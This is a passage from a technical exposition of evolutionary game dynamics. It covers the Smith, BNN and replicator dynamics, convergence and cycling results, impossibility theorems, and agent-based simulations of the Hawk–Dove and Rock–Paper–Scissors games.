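2. Both players then add a small amount h to their probability of using the strategy that won, and take h off their probability of using the one that lost. Near the edge of the range h shrinks, so that no probability leaves it.
3. An equation adds up the effect of all encounters on the distribution of mixed strategies.
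4. As h goes to zero, with time speeded up to compensate, this becomes an equation for a fluid flowing through the space of mixed strategies.

The theory covers symmetric zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If everyone plays rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each, paper beats rock in a quarter of encounters and loses to scissors in an eighth. An average encounter therefore raises each player's probability of paper by 0.125h, lowers that of scissors by the same amount, and leaves that of rock unchanged. The population's mix of strategies changes even though everyone in it is identical, which cannot happen when individuals inherit fixed probabilities.

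Pinasco and colleagues prove that a population in which everyone plays p is at rest exactly when p is a Nash equilibrium, and also exactly when p is a rest point of the replicator dynamic. These equivalences can hold only if p gives every pure strategy a positive probability. If everyone always plays rock, for example, no encounter has a winner, so nobody changes strategy, but rock is not a Nash equilibrium because paper beats it. They also prove that when individuals learn from single contests, the population's mean strategy follows the replicator dynamic, which biologists derived from births, for as long as h is the same for everyone.

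The restriction to zero-sum games matters. In the Hawk–Dove game, which is not zero-sum, a hawk always beats a dove, so a rule that rewards the winning strategy would make both players more hawkish after each contest between a hawk and a dove. The population would drift to all hawks, where everyone earns −2.

### Choosing from infinitely many strategies

The false rest point at 0.2 disappears if people can consider any probability of escalating, not just those in use. This requires a version of the Smith or BNN dynamic for an infinite strategy set, and *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out both. The population state becomes a probability distribution over the strategies. A second, fixed distribution, the reference measure, gives the chance that a person considers each alternative, and could be uniform. The switch rates are the same as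 for a finite strategy set, but sums over strategies become averages over the reference measure.

Suppose everyone in a Hawk–Dove population escalates with probability 0.2 and considers all probabilities equally often. Switching to probability v gains 0.4(v − 0.2), so people move to every v above 0.2, and the mean probability of escalating initially rises at a rate of about 0.068. This rate is the same under both dynamics because everyone initially earns the average payoff. The rest points of both dynamics are the distributions with mean 1/3, which are also the game's Nash equilibria in this wider sense.

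Rest points and Nash equilibria match exactly if the strategy set is compact (such as a range that includes its endpoints), payoffs are continuous, and the reference measure gives positive weight to every nonempty open subset. *Brown-von Neumann-Nash Dynamics* proves this for the BNN dynamic. The proof mostly follows the argument for finite lists, with K now the average of [F(s) − F̄]₊ over the reference measure. The new step shows that when K is zero, no strategy beats the average payoff, even one that people have zero probability of considering. If one did, nearby strategies would too, by continuity, and people have a positive probability of considering those, so K would be positive.

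*Pairwise comparison dynamics for games with continuous strategy space* (Cheung, 2014) proves that rest points and Nash equilibria coincide for the family of dynamics that contains the Smith dynamic. For the Smith dynamic, a short argument uses positive correlation. The inner product of motion and payoffs is the average of [F(s′) − F(s)]₊² over all pairs of a strategy s in use and an alternative s′. The motion is zero at a rest point, so this average is also zero. No alternative therefore beats a strategy in use, with continuity again ruling out exceptions.

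#### Why payoffs must be continuous

The war of attrition shows what can go wrong when payoffs are not continuous. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and nobody can wait longer than 3 time units. Two people who both wait until the end share the prize, so against someone who waits that long, waiting exactly 3 units pays noticeably more than waiting 2.99. Anderson and colleagues describe the Nash equilibrium, in which people either leave at a random time before 2 or stay to the end.

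Now suppose that people leave at random times up to 2.5 instead, following the same exponential distribution, and that the remaining 29 per cent stay until the end, at time 3. Those who leave early earn 0 on average and those who stay earn about 0.14, so this is not an equilibrium. But 3 is the only waiting time that beats the average, and if people consider all times between 0 and 3 with equal chances, the probability that they consider exactly 3 is zero. The population is therefore at rest under both the Smith and the BNN dynamic. Giving the time 3 a positive probability in the reference measure removes this false rest point.

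#### Strict equilibria that repel

The match between rest points and equilibria carries over to infinitely many strategies better than stability does. With finitely many strategies, a strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable under the replicator and BNN dynamics. Oechssler and Riedel (2001), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Infinite Strategy Spaces*, found that this can fail under the replicator dynamic when the strategies form a continuum, and *Brown-von Neumann-Nash Dynamics* has an example for BNN. In that example, a player using x against an opponent using y earns −x² + axy, where a is a positive constant. If everyone plays 0, any other x earns −x², so 0 is a strict equilibrium. But the population's mean strategy M changes at rate K(a/2 − 1)M, where K is positive, so M moves away from 0 whenever a is greater than 2.

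Kronik and Cohen's model, with a = 10, has the same feature. With a finite list of strategies, a population is close to an equilibrium when nearly everyone plays the equilibrium strategy. With a continuum, it can also be close when everyone plays a slightly different strategy, such as 0.1 instead of 0. The best reply to y is ay/2, which is farther from the equilibrium than y whenever a is greater than 2.

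## Whether populations reach their rest points

The rest points of the Smith dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria, but a population may never come to rest, and it may move away from an equilibrium that it starts very close to. Sandholm uses the same coordination game as Osawa, but with the strategies renumbered, so that two people get 1 each if they both choose strategy 1 and 2 each if they both choose strategy 2. If a share x of the population uses strategy 1, the mixed Nash equilibrium is now at x = 2/3. The Smith dynamic is:

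- ẋ = −x(2 − 3x) if x is at most 2/3;
- ẋ = (1 − x)(3x − 2) if x is at least 2/3.

When exactly 2/3 of the population plays strategy 1, nobody switches. Slightly above 2/3, strategy 1 has the higher payoff, so people switch to it, and every switch increases its payoff advantage. A population that starts at 0.67 reaches 99 per cent strategy 1 after about 8 time units, while one that starts at 0.66 falls to 1 per cent after about 4.4.

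### Games with a potential

To prove that a population settles down, mathematicians look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that depends only on the current state and keeps falling (or rising) until the population comes to rest. If one exists, the population can never return to a state it has left, so it cannot cycle.

In a potential game, such a quantity is a function f of the state whose partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is the payoff Fᵢ. When a few people switch from i to j, f changes in proportion to Fⱼ − Fᵢ, so switches to better strategies raise it. The rate of change of f is F(x)·ẋ, the inner product in the definition of positive correlation, so f rises whenever the state moves under a dynamic with positive correlation. If the dynamic also has Nash stationarity, Sandholm shows that every path approaches the set of Nash equilibria. An equilibrium with no others nearby is asymptotically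 stable exactly when it is a local maximum of f.

In the coordination game, f is (x² + 2(1 − x)²)/2. It equals 1 at x = 0 and 1/2 at x = 1, and its minimum is 1/3 at the mixed equilibrium, x = 2/3. If we add a third strategy that pays 3 to two people who both choose it, the game has seven Nash equilibria, of which only the three pure ones are local maxima.

Any game with two strategies has a potential along the line of states, namely any function whose slope is the payoff difference. For the Hawk–Dove game, one such function is x − 3x²/2, which has its maximum at x = 1/3. This potential rises from 0 to 1/6 as the population moves from all doves to the equilibrium, while the average payoff falls, so it does not measure how well off people are.

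Road traffic is the main application. An extra driver on route i delays the users of route j by as much as an extra driver on j delays the users of i, because both delays arise on the roads that the routes share. This symmetry guarantees that the game has a potential. If delays also increase with traffic, only the global maxima of the potential are equilibria, so drivers who follow the Smith dynamic approach a Wardrop equilibrium from any starting point.

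### Contractive games and Smith's function

The symmetry fails at a junction where a side road gives way to a main road, because traffic on the main road delays the side road much more than the reverse. Smith therefore proved convergence under a weaker condition on costs, which corresponds to a contractive game:

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all population states x and y.

If the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ, the game is strictly contractive and has only one Nash equilibrium. In the Hawk–Dove game, where x and y are shares of hawks, the left-hand side is −3(y − x)². In the coordination game it is +3(y − x)², so that game is not contractive.

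Contractive games need not have a potential, so Smith built a Lyapunov function from the switching rule:

Ψ(x) = ½ × the sum of xᵢ[Fⱼ(x) − Fᵢ(x)]₊² over all pairs of strategies i and j.

Ψ is the sum of half the squared gain from every profitable switch, weighted by the share of the population that could make it. With 20 per cent hawks, the other 80 per cent could each gain 0.4 by switching to hawk, so Ψ = ½ × 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.064. No term is negative, so Ψ is zero only if nobody could gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

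To see why Ψ falls, we can separate the effect of people switching from the effect of payoffs changing.

- *People switch while payoffs stay fixed.* Someone who moves from i to a better strategy j no longer has anything to gain from j, and has less to gain from any strategy that is better still. Ψ therefore falls whenever anybody switches.
- *Payoffs change while everyone keeps their strategy.* The term for i and j changes at rate xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊(Ḟⱼ − Ḟᵢ), where the dots denote rates of change. But xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ is the flow of people from i to j under the Smith dynamic. Adding up all pairs therefore gives ẋ·Ḟ, which is never positive in a contractive game.

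At 20 per cent hawks, switching lowers Ψ at a rate of 0.026 and the change in payoffs lowers it at a rate of 0.307. In the coordination game at x = 0.7, switching lowers Ψ at a rate of 0.00015, but the change in payoffs raises it at a rate of 0.0027. People are moving to a strategy that becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so the possible gains grow.

In a contractive game Ψ falls until nobody switches, so the population approaches the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, extend the proof to other pairwise comparison dynamics if the switch rate depends only on the gain and the strategy people are moving to. If it also depends on the strategy they are leaving, a good strategy may lose its users faster than a bad one, and the population may not converge.

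Other dynamics require different Lyapunov functions. In the table, x* is the equilibrium, and the last column gives the function's value in a Hawk–Dove population with 20 per cent hawks.

| Dynamic | Quantity that falls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Half the squared gain from each profitable switch, added up over the population | 0.064 |
| BNN | Half the sum of the squared amounts by which strategies beat the average | 0.051 |
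| Best response | The amount by which the best strategy beats the average | 0.320 |
| Replicator | The sum of x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ) over the strategies used at x* | 0.049 |
| Projection | The squared distance from x* | 0.036 |

The Lyapunov functions for the Smith, BNN and best response dynamics measure the gains people could still make by switching strategies. Those for the replicator and projection dynamics measure distance from an equilibrium x*, and they are certain to keep falling only in strictly contractive games. For the replicator dynamic, every strategy used at x* must also be present at the start.

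### Stability close to an equilibrium

Most games with many strategies are neither contractive nor potential games, but a population that starts near an equilibrium may still converge to it. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) proves that it does if the equilibrium is a regular ESS and the population follows the Smith, BNN or best response dynamic. An ESS is regular if every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use and the game is strictly contractive near the ESS for moves among the strategies in use. Ross Cressman had already proved a similar result for copying rules.

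If all strategies are in use at the ESS, the game is contractive around it and the Lyapunov functions above work without change. Suppose instead that we add a third strategy to the Hawk–Dove game that earns less than 2/3 at the equilibrium. Nearby populations can include a few people who use it. As they switch to other strategies, they may upset the balance between hawks and doves, so Ψ can rise temporarily. Sandholm adds to Ψ a large constant times the share of people using strategies absent at the ESS. This share falls fast enough near the equilibrium to outweigh any rise in Ψ.

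Sandholm left open whether the result holds for every ESS. With only two strategies it does.

### Slow revisions and slow payoffs

The proofs so far assume memoryless clocks and payoffs that respond immediately to the population state.

In the model by Kara and colleagues, people must complete several stages of a strategy before they can revise it. Kara and colleagues prove that under pairwise comparison rules, the population still converges to the set of Nash equilibria in every potential game, regardless of the number of stages or how fast people complete them. In strictly contractive games, their proof covers a narrower set of rules, which includes Smith's, and requires people to complete stages quickly compared with how often they switch strategies. The users of each strategy then spread almost evenly over its stages, and the model behaves much like the ordinary one. In a Rock–Paper–Scissors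 game with four stages per strategy and payoffs of 3 for a win and −2 for a loss, the proof requires people to complete at least about 5.8 stages per unit of time. Kara and colleagues do not know whether convergence can fail below that rate.

Park, Martins and Shamma (2019), in *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model*, allow payoffs to have their own equation of motion. Drivers might judge a route by last week's delays, for example, or extrapolate from recent trends. A convergence proof can still use Smith's function Ψ, because switching lowers Ψ whatever mechanism produces the payoffs p, so Ψ can rise no faster than ẋ·ṗ. Control engineers call a system with this property passive, by analogy with a device that cannot release more energy than it has taken in. Park and colleagues treat the population and the payoff mechanism as two connected systems and prove convergence when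 both satisfy suitable versions of this condition. The population then approaches the Nash equilibria of the game defined by the values the payoffs settle to when the shares stay constant.

Suppose the payoff difference people perceive between hawk and dove moves towards the true difference at a rate equal to the error in their perception. Under the Smith rule, the share of hawks then overshoots 1/3 and oscillates around it, but the swings die out.

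### Rock–Paper–Scissors

In Rock–Paper–Scissors with payoffs of w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a draw, rock's average payoff is w × (share of scissors) − l × (share of paper), and the payoffs of paper and scissors follow the same pattern. The only Nash equilibrium has equal shares of all three. The game is strictly contractive if w is greater than l, contractive if they are equal, and not contractive if l is greater than w.

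| | w > l | w = l | w < l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Converges to equal shares | Cycles for ever on a closed loop | Spirals out towards the edge |
| Smith, BNN, best response | Converge to equal shares | Converge to equal shares | Approach a persistent cycle |

In standard rock-paper-scissors, where w = l = 1, the average payoff is always zero, so under the replicator dynamic each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. A population that starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors has a product of 1/32. It never reaches the equilibrium, where the shares are equal and their product is 1/27. Instead, it circles the equilibrium and returns to its starting point on each lap.

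Smith's function, however, keeps falling in this game. Switching lowers it, and the change in payoffs has no effect on it because ẋ·Ḟ is zero.

Positive correlation and Nash stationarity are not enough to guarantee convergence in the standard game. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a variant of BNN that has both properties but cycles from many starting points. In this variant, people switch to a strategy much more slowly while the strategy it beats is doing well. For instance, they are slow to take up rock while scissors is well above average, so the population keeps moving toward scissors for too long and overshoots.

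#### When losses exceed wins

If a win gives a payoff of 1 and a loss gives −2, the product of the strategies' shares falls under the replicator dynamic at every state except equal shares. The population therefore spirals outwards and stays longer near each pure state with each cycle.

Under the Smith dynamic, the change in payoffs now raises Ψ. Close to the equilibrium, this effect is proportional to the square of the payoff differences, while the effect of switching is proportional to their cube and therefore smaller, so Ψ rises and the population moves away. It cannot come to rest anywhere else, because the game has no other Nash equilibrium. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path confined to a two-dimensional region without rest points must approach a closed loop or already be on one. The states of a three-strategy game form a triangle, so the population ends up in a cycle. This conclusion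 does not carry over to the replicator dynamic, because the corners of the triangle are rest points under that dynamic.

Under the best response dynamic, the population moves in a straight line towards the current best reply until another strategy becomes better, and then turns (Viossat, 2012, *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*). From any start except equal shares, it approaches a triangular cycle named after Lloyd Shapley, who found a similar cycle in 1964. The shares at the corners of the triangle are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Over time, the average state under the replicator dynamic also approaches this triangle, but does not settle at any point on it.

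The population's average payoff is −1/3 at the equilibrium, where shares are equal, and higher at every other state, so failing to reach equilibrium does not hurt the population as a whole.

With four or more strategies, paths can also be chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Sandholm gives an example under the replicator dynamic.

### Games in which whole families of dynamics fail

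A modeller might hope to avoid cycles by choosing a better switching rule. In 1996 Josef Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels gave an example that rules this out for a large family of dynamics. The payoffs to the row strategy, for a small number ε, are:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | −1 | ε |
| **2** | ε | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **3** | −1 | ε | 0 | 0 |
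| **4** | 0 | −1 | ε | 0 |

If ε is zero, this is a potential game with potential function f = −(x₁x₃ + x₂x₄). This function reaches its maximum of zero when at least one of strategies 1 and 3 is unused and at least one of strategies 2 and 4 is unused. These states form a closed loop that passes through all four pure states, and any dynamic with positive correlation draws nearby populations towards it.

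If ε is slightly positive, strategy 2 is the best reply to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 3 and 1 to 4. The only Nash equilibrium is now at equal shares, far from the loop. But if the dynamic depends continuously on payoffs and the change in payoffs is small enough, a population that starts near the loop still stays near it. Under a dynamic with Nash stationarity, that population never settles, because there are no Nash equilibria near the loop.

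#### Populations that do not know each other's payoffs

In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a result that assumes a limit on information instead of positive correlation. It concerns uncoupled dynamics, in which the members of each population revise their strategies without using the payoffs of other populations. All the rules in this report are uncoupled.

Consider three populations whose members choose heads or tails. Members of population 1 earn 1 if they mismatch population 2, members of 2 if they mismatch 3, and members of 3 if they mismatch 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, half of each population choose heads. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the amounts by which the shares of heads exceed one half. Near the equilibrium, the Smith dynamic is approximately

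ẏ₁ = −y₂, ẏ₂ = −y₃, ẏ₃ = −y₁.

If the three deviations are equal, they shrink at rate 1. Any other deviation has a part that spirals outwards and grows at rate 1/2 in two dimensions. These growth rates, −1, 1/2 and 1/2, add up to zero, and Hart and Mas-Colell's argument shows that they must do so for any uncoupled dynamic with Nash equilibria as rest points:

1. Change only population 3's payoffs, so that its members are indifferent when 60 per cent of population 1 choose heads. In the new equilibrium, population 1 has 60 per cent heads and the others have half.
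2. Population 1 cannot respond to the change in population 3's payoffs. So in the original game too, it must stay still at 60 per cent heads whenever the other populations are at one half.
3. The same holds for any other percentage. Near the equilibrium, then, population 1's rate of change does not depend on its own share of heads. By the same argument, neither do those of the other populations.
4. The sum of the growth rates near a rest point equals the sum of these own-share effects, so it is zero.

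The growth rates therefore cannot all be negative, so deviations grow in at least one direction unless the linear approximation is degenerate. Sandholm notes that, under Nash stationarity, almost no starting points therefore lead to equilibrium. The argument does not apply to a single Hawk–Dove population, because its members' payoffs depend on the population's own state.

### The impossibility theorem

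In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues make no assumptions about incentives or information. They require only that the current state determines the future path and that the path depends continuously on the starting point. They prove that there is a game in which no such dynamic converges to the Nash equilibria, under a demanding definition of convergence.

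Their definition of convergence uses chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if the population could leave it and return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Rest points and cycles are examples. A dynamic converges under this definition if its chain recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria.

The game has two players with three strategies each, and its Nash equilibria form a closed ring in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. Milionis and colleagues use the Conley index, a topological measure of how a dynamic behaves around a set of states. The idea can be illustrated with a loop of string:

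1. Suppose the dynamic converges. Then it eventually carries the whole space into a thin band around the ring.
2. Lay a loop of string once around the band. The whole space has no holes, so the string can be shrunk to a point if it may leave the band.
3. Let the dynamic carry every stage of the shrinking along until all of them are inside the band. This would shrink the string to a point without leaving the band.
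4. That is impossible, because the band has a hole in the middle.

So some states always stay away from the ring. Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, at which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their method works for gains up to about 0.09. This version also holds for games whose payoffs differ slightly from the original's.

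#### What the theorem leaves open

Games with a ring of equilibria are exceptional. For nondegenerate games, where the equilibria are isolated points, Milionis and colleagues describe a dynamic that converges. The population moves straight towards an equilibrium chosen in advance, slowing down as the possible gains shrink and stopping at any equilibrium it reaches. This is a poor model of behaviour because, if the mixed equilibrium were chosen in the coordination game, people would leave the better strategy for the worse one until the shares reached 2/3 and 1/3.

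*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that the theorem depends on its definition of convergence as well as on the unusual game. If convergence requires only that every path end at some Nash equilibrium, the straight-line dynamic converges in every game, including the one with the ring. The argument with the string does not apply because the dynamic draws the population to one point of the ring rather than to the whole ring.

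They conclude that the real obstacle is computation. Following the straight-line dynamic requires knowing an equilibrium, and finding one is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. They prove that calculating even a single step is as hard, because a step reveals a line on which the chosen equilibrium lies, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. Calculating a step of the Smith dynamic only requires comparing payoffs in pairs.

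Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no dynamic with easily computed steps converges to equilibrium in every game, unless all PPAD problems have efficient algorithms. They prove a similar result for dynamics with an easily computed Lyapunov function. If such a dynamic existed for every game, two classes of problems that most experts believe to be different would be the same. The conjecture remains open, and they argue that it may be hard to prove because a dynamic could imitate BNN with extremely small steps for as long as anyone has time to observe it, and only converge later. Observing it would reveal nothing about the equilibria that could not be calculated from the payoffs.

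These theorems do not cover random dynamics. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that some uncoupled rules with randomness reach approximate equilibria almost certainly.

#### Predicting where populations do go

*Swim till You Sink* (2024) studies the chain recurrent states because dynamics can fail to converge. For the replicator dynamic, each connected group of these states contains at least one sink equilibrium, a set of pure-strategy combinations that players cannot leave by switching one at a time, each to their own advantage. In the mismatching game, for example, suppose play starts at heads, heads, tails. Player 1 gains by switching to tails, then player 3 gains by switching to heads, and so on through six combinations back to the start. Under the replicator dynamic, almost all paths in the three-population version approach this six-step cycle.

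Nash equilibrium can be a poor guide even to which strategies survive. Viossat constructs a six-strategy game that combines two Rock–Paper–Scissors games in which losses exceed wins. The only Nash equilibrium is an equal mix of strategies 1, 2 and 3. When the population cycles among these three under the best response dynamic, their shares at a corner of the cycle are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. Strategy 4 then earns 11/13 while the best of the three earns 0, so people switch to strategy 4. From there they cycle among strategies 4, 5 and 6 forever, and all three equilibrium strategies die out. This happens from almost every starting point, and also in every game with sufficiently similar payoffs.

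### Dominated strategies that survive

A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy earns more in every state. Such a strategy is never part of a Nash equilibrium, so under the Smith dynamic it dies out along any path that converges. But a dominated strategy can survive if the population keeps cycling.

Twin, the inferior copy of Scissors that survives under the projection dynamic, can also survive under the Smith dynamic. Sandholm adds it to Rock–Paper–Scissors with wins of 1 and losses of 2, where it always earns d less than Scissors. Let d = 0.1 and suppose 20 per cent of the population use Rock, 60 per cent Paper, 10 per cent Scissors and 10 per cent Twin.

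| Strategy | Payoff | Share | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.62 |
| Paper | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.26 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.49 |
| Twin | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.39 |

Nobody should use Twin, but people compare it with their own current strategy, and at this moment it is much better than Rock or Paper. Each Twin user switches to Scissors at a rate of only 0.1. Before many have switched, the cycle moves on, and the next wave of people leaving Paper replenishes Twin. Twin's share keeps returning to at least 10 per cent when d is at most 0.31, and to at least 1 per cent even at d = 0.66, where Twin earns far less than Scissors.

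Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) studied continuous dynamics with positive correlation and Nash stationarity in which the best strategy gains users even when nobody uses it yet. They proved that for every such dynamic, some game has a strictly dominated strategy that survives forever. The result covers a population that mostly copies but occasionally compares strategies directly. Adding a little direct comparison removes the replicator dynamic's rest points that are not Nash equilibria, but in some games it also lets a strategy survive that pure copying would eliminate.

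## Checking the equations against simulated populations

The equations follow the expected change in the share of a population using each strategy, while a simulation follows each individual. Comparing the two shows whether the equations describe a finite population. It also shows how much the outcome depends on details of the individuals' behaviour, such as whose payoffs they see and whether they all revise their strategies at once. Some of these details change where the population comes to rest.

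### Simulating the Smith protocol

Suppose N agents play the Hawk–Dove game. The largest possible gain from switching is 2, for a hawk in a population of hawks, so let each agent receive chances to switch at rate R = 2.

1. Give every agent a starting strategy, for example dove, and set the time to zero.
2. Advance the time by a random amount from an exponential distribution with mean 1/(2N), the average wait until the next clock rings.
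3. Pick one agent at random. This is the agent whose clock has rung.
4. Calculate the agent's average payoff against the other N − 1 agents, and the average payoff it would get against the same agents with the other strategy.
5. If the other strategy pays more by an amount d, the agent switches with probability d/2. Otherwise it keeps its strategy.
6. Record the time and the share of hawks, and return to step 2.

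Each agent's clock rings twice per unit of time on average. Step 5 divides by 2 to cancel this, so agents switch at rate d, as the Smith protocol requires. *Agent-based models vs ODE models* instead defines the unit of time as the time in which each agent gets one chance to revise on average. A program that combines this definition with step 5 produces a curve of the right shape, but the population takes twice as long to follow it.

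The result to plot is the share of hawks over time, for several separate runs, on the same axes as the solution of the equation. For a population that starts with no hawks, the solution is

x(t) = (e²ᵗ − 1)/(3e²ᵗ − 1).

With 1,000 agents, the simulation should give roughly these numbers. The last column is the standard deviation between runs, calculated with the usual approximation for small deviations.

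| Time | Hawks according to the equation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 164 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 8 |
| 1 | 302 | 5 |
| 2 | 329 | 2 |

Only doves switch while there are too few hawks, so the number of hawks never falls, and it stops at exactly 333. Chance affects how long a run takes but not where it ends, so a run that goes past 333 is not following this protocol.

The free program *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics in 1 population* can also run such models. Its documentation describes a "pairwise-difference" method in which an agent compares two candidates. This is the Smith rule if the candidates are strategies and proportional imitation if they are other agents. The program includes logit choice, but users enter the base-10 logarithm of the noise level η, so they enter −1 for η = 0.1. Entering 0.1 sets η to about 1.26.

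### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Thomas Kurtz proved the basic result in 1970. It applies when the mean dynamic is Lipschitz continuous and the simulated populations' starting points converge to that of the equation's solution as the population size N grows. For any finite time T and any margin ε > 0, the probability that the simulated shares stay within ε of the solution from time 0 to T then approaches one as N grows.

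Sandholm explains this by the law of large numbers. Agents in a large population make many revisions in a short interval, but each one changes the state by only 1/N. The state therefore hardly moves, so the revisions happen under nearly the same conditions and their average effect is close to its expected value. Michel Benaïm and Jörgen Weibull later proved that the probability of leaving the margin falls exponentially with N. Typical deviations shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, so a population 100 times as large follows the curve ten times as closely.

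The theorem fixes T first and then requires a population large enough for that T, so a simulation with a given population can still leave the curve at some later time. Sandholm points out that it certainly will if agents always have some chance of switching from any strategy to any other, as under logit choice. Such a population visits every possible state again and again, including all doves and all hawks, although it may spend nearly all its time close to the rest point. The Smith protocol avoids these departures in the Hawk–Dove game because nobody switches once the population reaches its balance.

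### When the last hawk dies

With reproduction or imitation, a finite population can get stuck at a state that is unstable under the equation. This can happen in the Moran process with 3 added to every Hawk–Dove payoff. A newborn replaces a random animal and uses each strategy with probability proportional to its users' total payoff. In a large population, the expected motion follows the replicator dynamic at a varying speed, so a few hawks among doves should multiply.

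In a population of ten with one hawk, the hawk earns 5 and each dove earns 35/9, so the newborn is a hawk with probability 5/40 = 1/8. The number of hawks rises with probability 9/10 × 1/8 = 9/80 and falls with probability 1/10 × 7/8 = 7/80. The next change in that number therefore removes the only hawk with probability 7/16. Even in a very large population, a single hawk's line eventually dies out with probability 4/5.

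A population of ten that starts with three hawks becomes uniform after about 83 deaths on average, ending with all doves in 78 per cent of runs and all hawks in the rest. The typical waiting time is multiplied by about 2.7 for every 25 or so animals added, so a simulated population of 1,000 would practically never become uniform.

Some copying rules avoid this risk. If agents copy only those with a higher average payoff, the last hawk among doves has nobody to copy, so it always survives.

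Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, simulated a Moran process with 1,024 agents playing Rock–Paper–Scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss. With these payoffs, the replicator dynamic spirals outwards for ever. In the simulation, one strategy soon died out, then another, leaving only scissors. The survivor differs at random from run to run. They add that strategies can also die out when the replicator equation predicts a return to equal shares. The average over many runs would show roughly equal shares of the three strategies, although each run ends with only one, so it is important to plot individual runs.

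### One match instead of the average payoff

In step 4, agents know their average payoff against the whole population. A programmer might instead have each agent play two matches when its clock rings, one with its current strategy and one with the alternative, each against a random opponent. If the alternative earns more, the agent switches at a rate equal to the gain. This change moves the rest point as well as adding noise.

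Let x be the share of hawks. The match played as hawk and the match played as dove can have four combinations of results:

| Payoff as hawk | Payoff as dove | Probability | Hawk's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | x(1 − x) | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | (1 − x)² | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | x² | −2 |
| −2 | 1 | x(1 − x) | −3 |

A dove therefore switches at the average rate 2x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = (1 − x)(1 + x), and a hawk at the average rate 2x² + 3x(1 − x) = x(3 − x). The mean dynamic is

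ẋ = (1 − x)²(1 + x) − x²(3 − x) = 1 − x − 4x² + 2x³,

which is zero at x ≈ 0.427. At the Nash equilibrium, x = 1/3, each dove and each hawk switches at the same rate, 8/9. But there are twice as many doves, so the share of hawks rises at rate 8/27.

The same equation can be written as

ẋ = ½(1 − 3x) + (½ − x)S,

where S is the average size of the payoff difference between the two matches, ignoring its sign. The first term pulls the population towards 1/3 and the second towards 1/2. With expected payoffs, S is |1 − 3x|, which is zero at the equilibrium, so the second pull disappears there. With single matches, S is 16/9 at the equilibrium, because one match as hawk and one as dove always give different payoffs.

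If agents average the results of several matches with each strategy, S shrinks and the rest point moves back towards 1/3, but slowly:

| Matches with each strategy | Share of hawks at rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 |
| 10 | 0.376 |
| 100 | 0.35 |
| Expected payoffs | 0.333 |

A small change to the program changes the rest point. If the agent plays a single match and calculates what the other strategy would have earned against the same opponent, a dove switches at rate 1 − x and a hawk at rate 2x. The population then rests where (1 − x)² = 2x², at x ≈ 0.414.

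A simulation needs enough agents to detect the shift. Agents keep switching strategies when the share of hawks is 0.427, so the share fluctuates, with a standard deviation of about 0.012 for 1,000 agents and 0.084 for 20. With 20 agents, a single snapshot would not be enough to distinguish 0.427 from 1/3.

#### Why proportional imitation keeps 1/3

Now suppose that each agent plays one match, looks at one random other agent who has also played one match, and copies that agent's strategy at a rate equal to the difference if the other earned more. Doves who observe hawks make up a share (1 − x)x of the population, and hawks who observe doves make up the same share. The average rates of switching after such a comparison are the ones in the last example, so

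ẋ = x(1 − x)[(1 − x)(1 + x) − x(3 − x)] = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

This is the replicator dynamic, and using single matches adds no error. Both flows have the same weight, so only the difference between the two switching rates matters, and this difference equals the average payoff difference. Under the Smith rule, the flows have weights 1 − x and x, so the noise cancels only if x = 1/2.

This result requires proportional copying. In an earlier example, agents who copied anyone with a better single result, however small the difference, settled at one half.

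### Rules based on experienced payoffs

Some theories include sampling in the behaviour they describe. Under the "best experienced payoff" rule, an agent tries each strategy against a new random opponent and adopts the one that did better, breaking ties at random. In the Hawk–Dove game, hawk does better exactly when it meets a dove. The equation is therefore ẋ = 1 − 2x, the same as for agents who choose the best reply to a sample of one, and the population settles at half hawks.

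*Introduction to evolutionary game theory*, a chapter of the same online textbook as *Agent-based models vs ODE models*, compares this rule with proportional imitation in the coordination game from the earlier sections, where two A-users get 1 each and two B-users get 2 each. Let y be the share of B-users. A test of B pays 2 with probability y and otherwise nothing, so B does better with probability y. Both tests pay nothing with probability y(1 − y), and half of these ties go to B. The equation is

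ẏ = y + ½y(1 − y) − y = ½y(1 − y),

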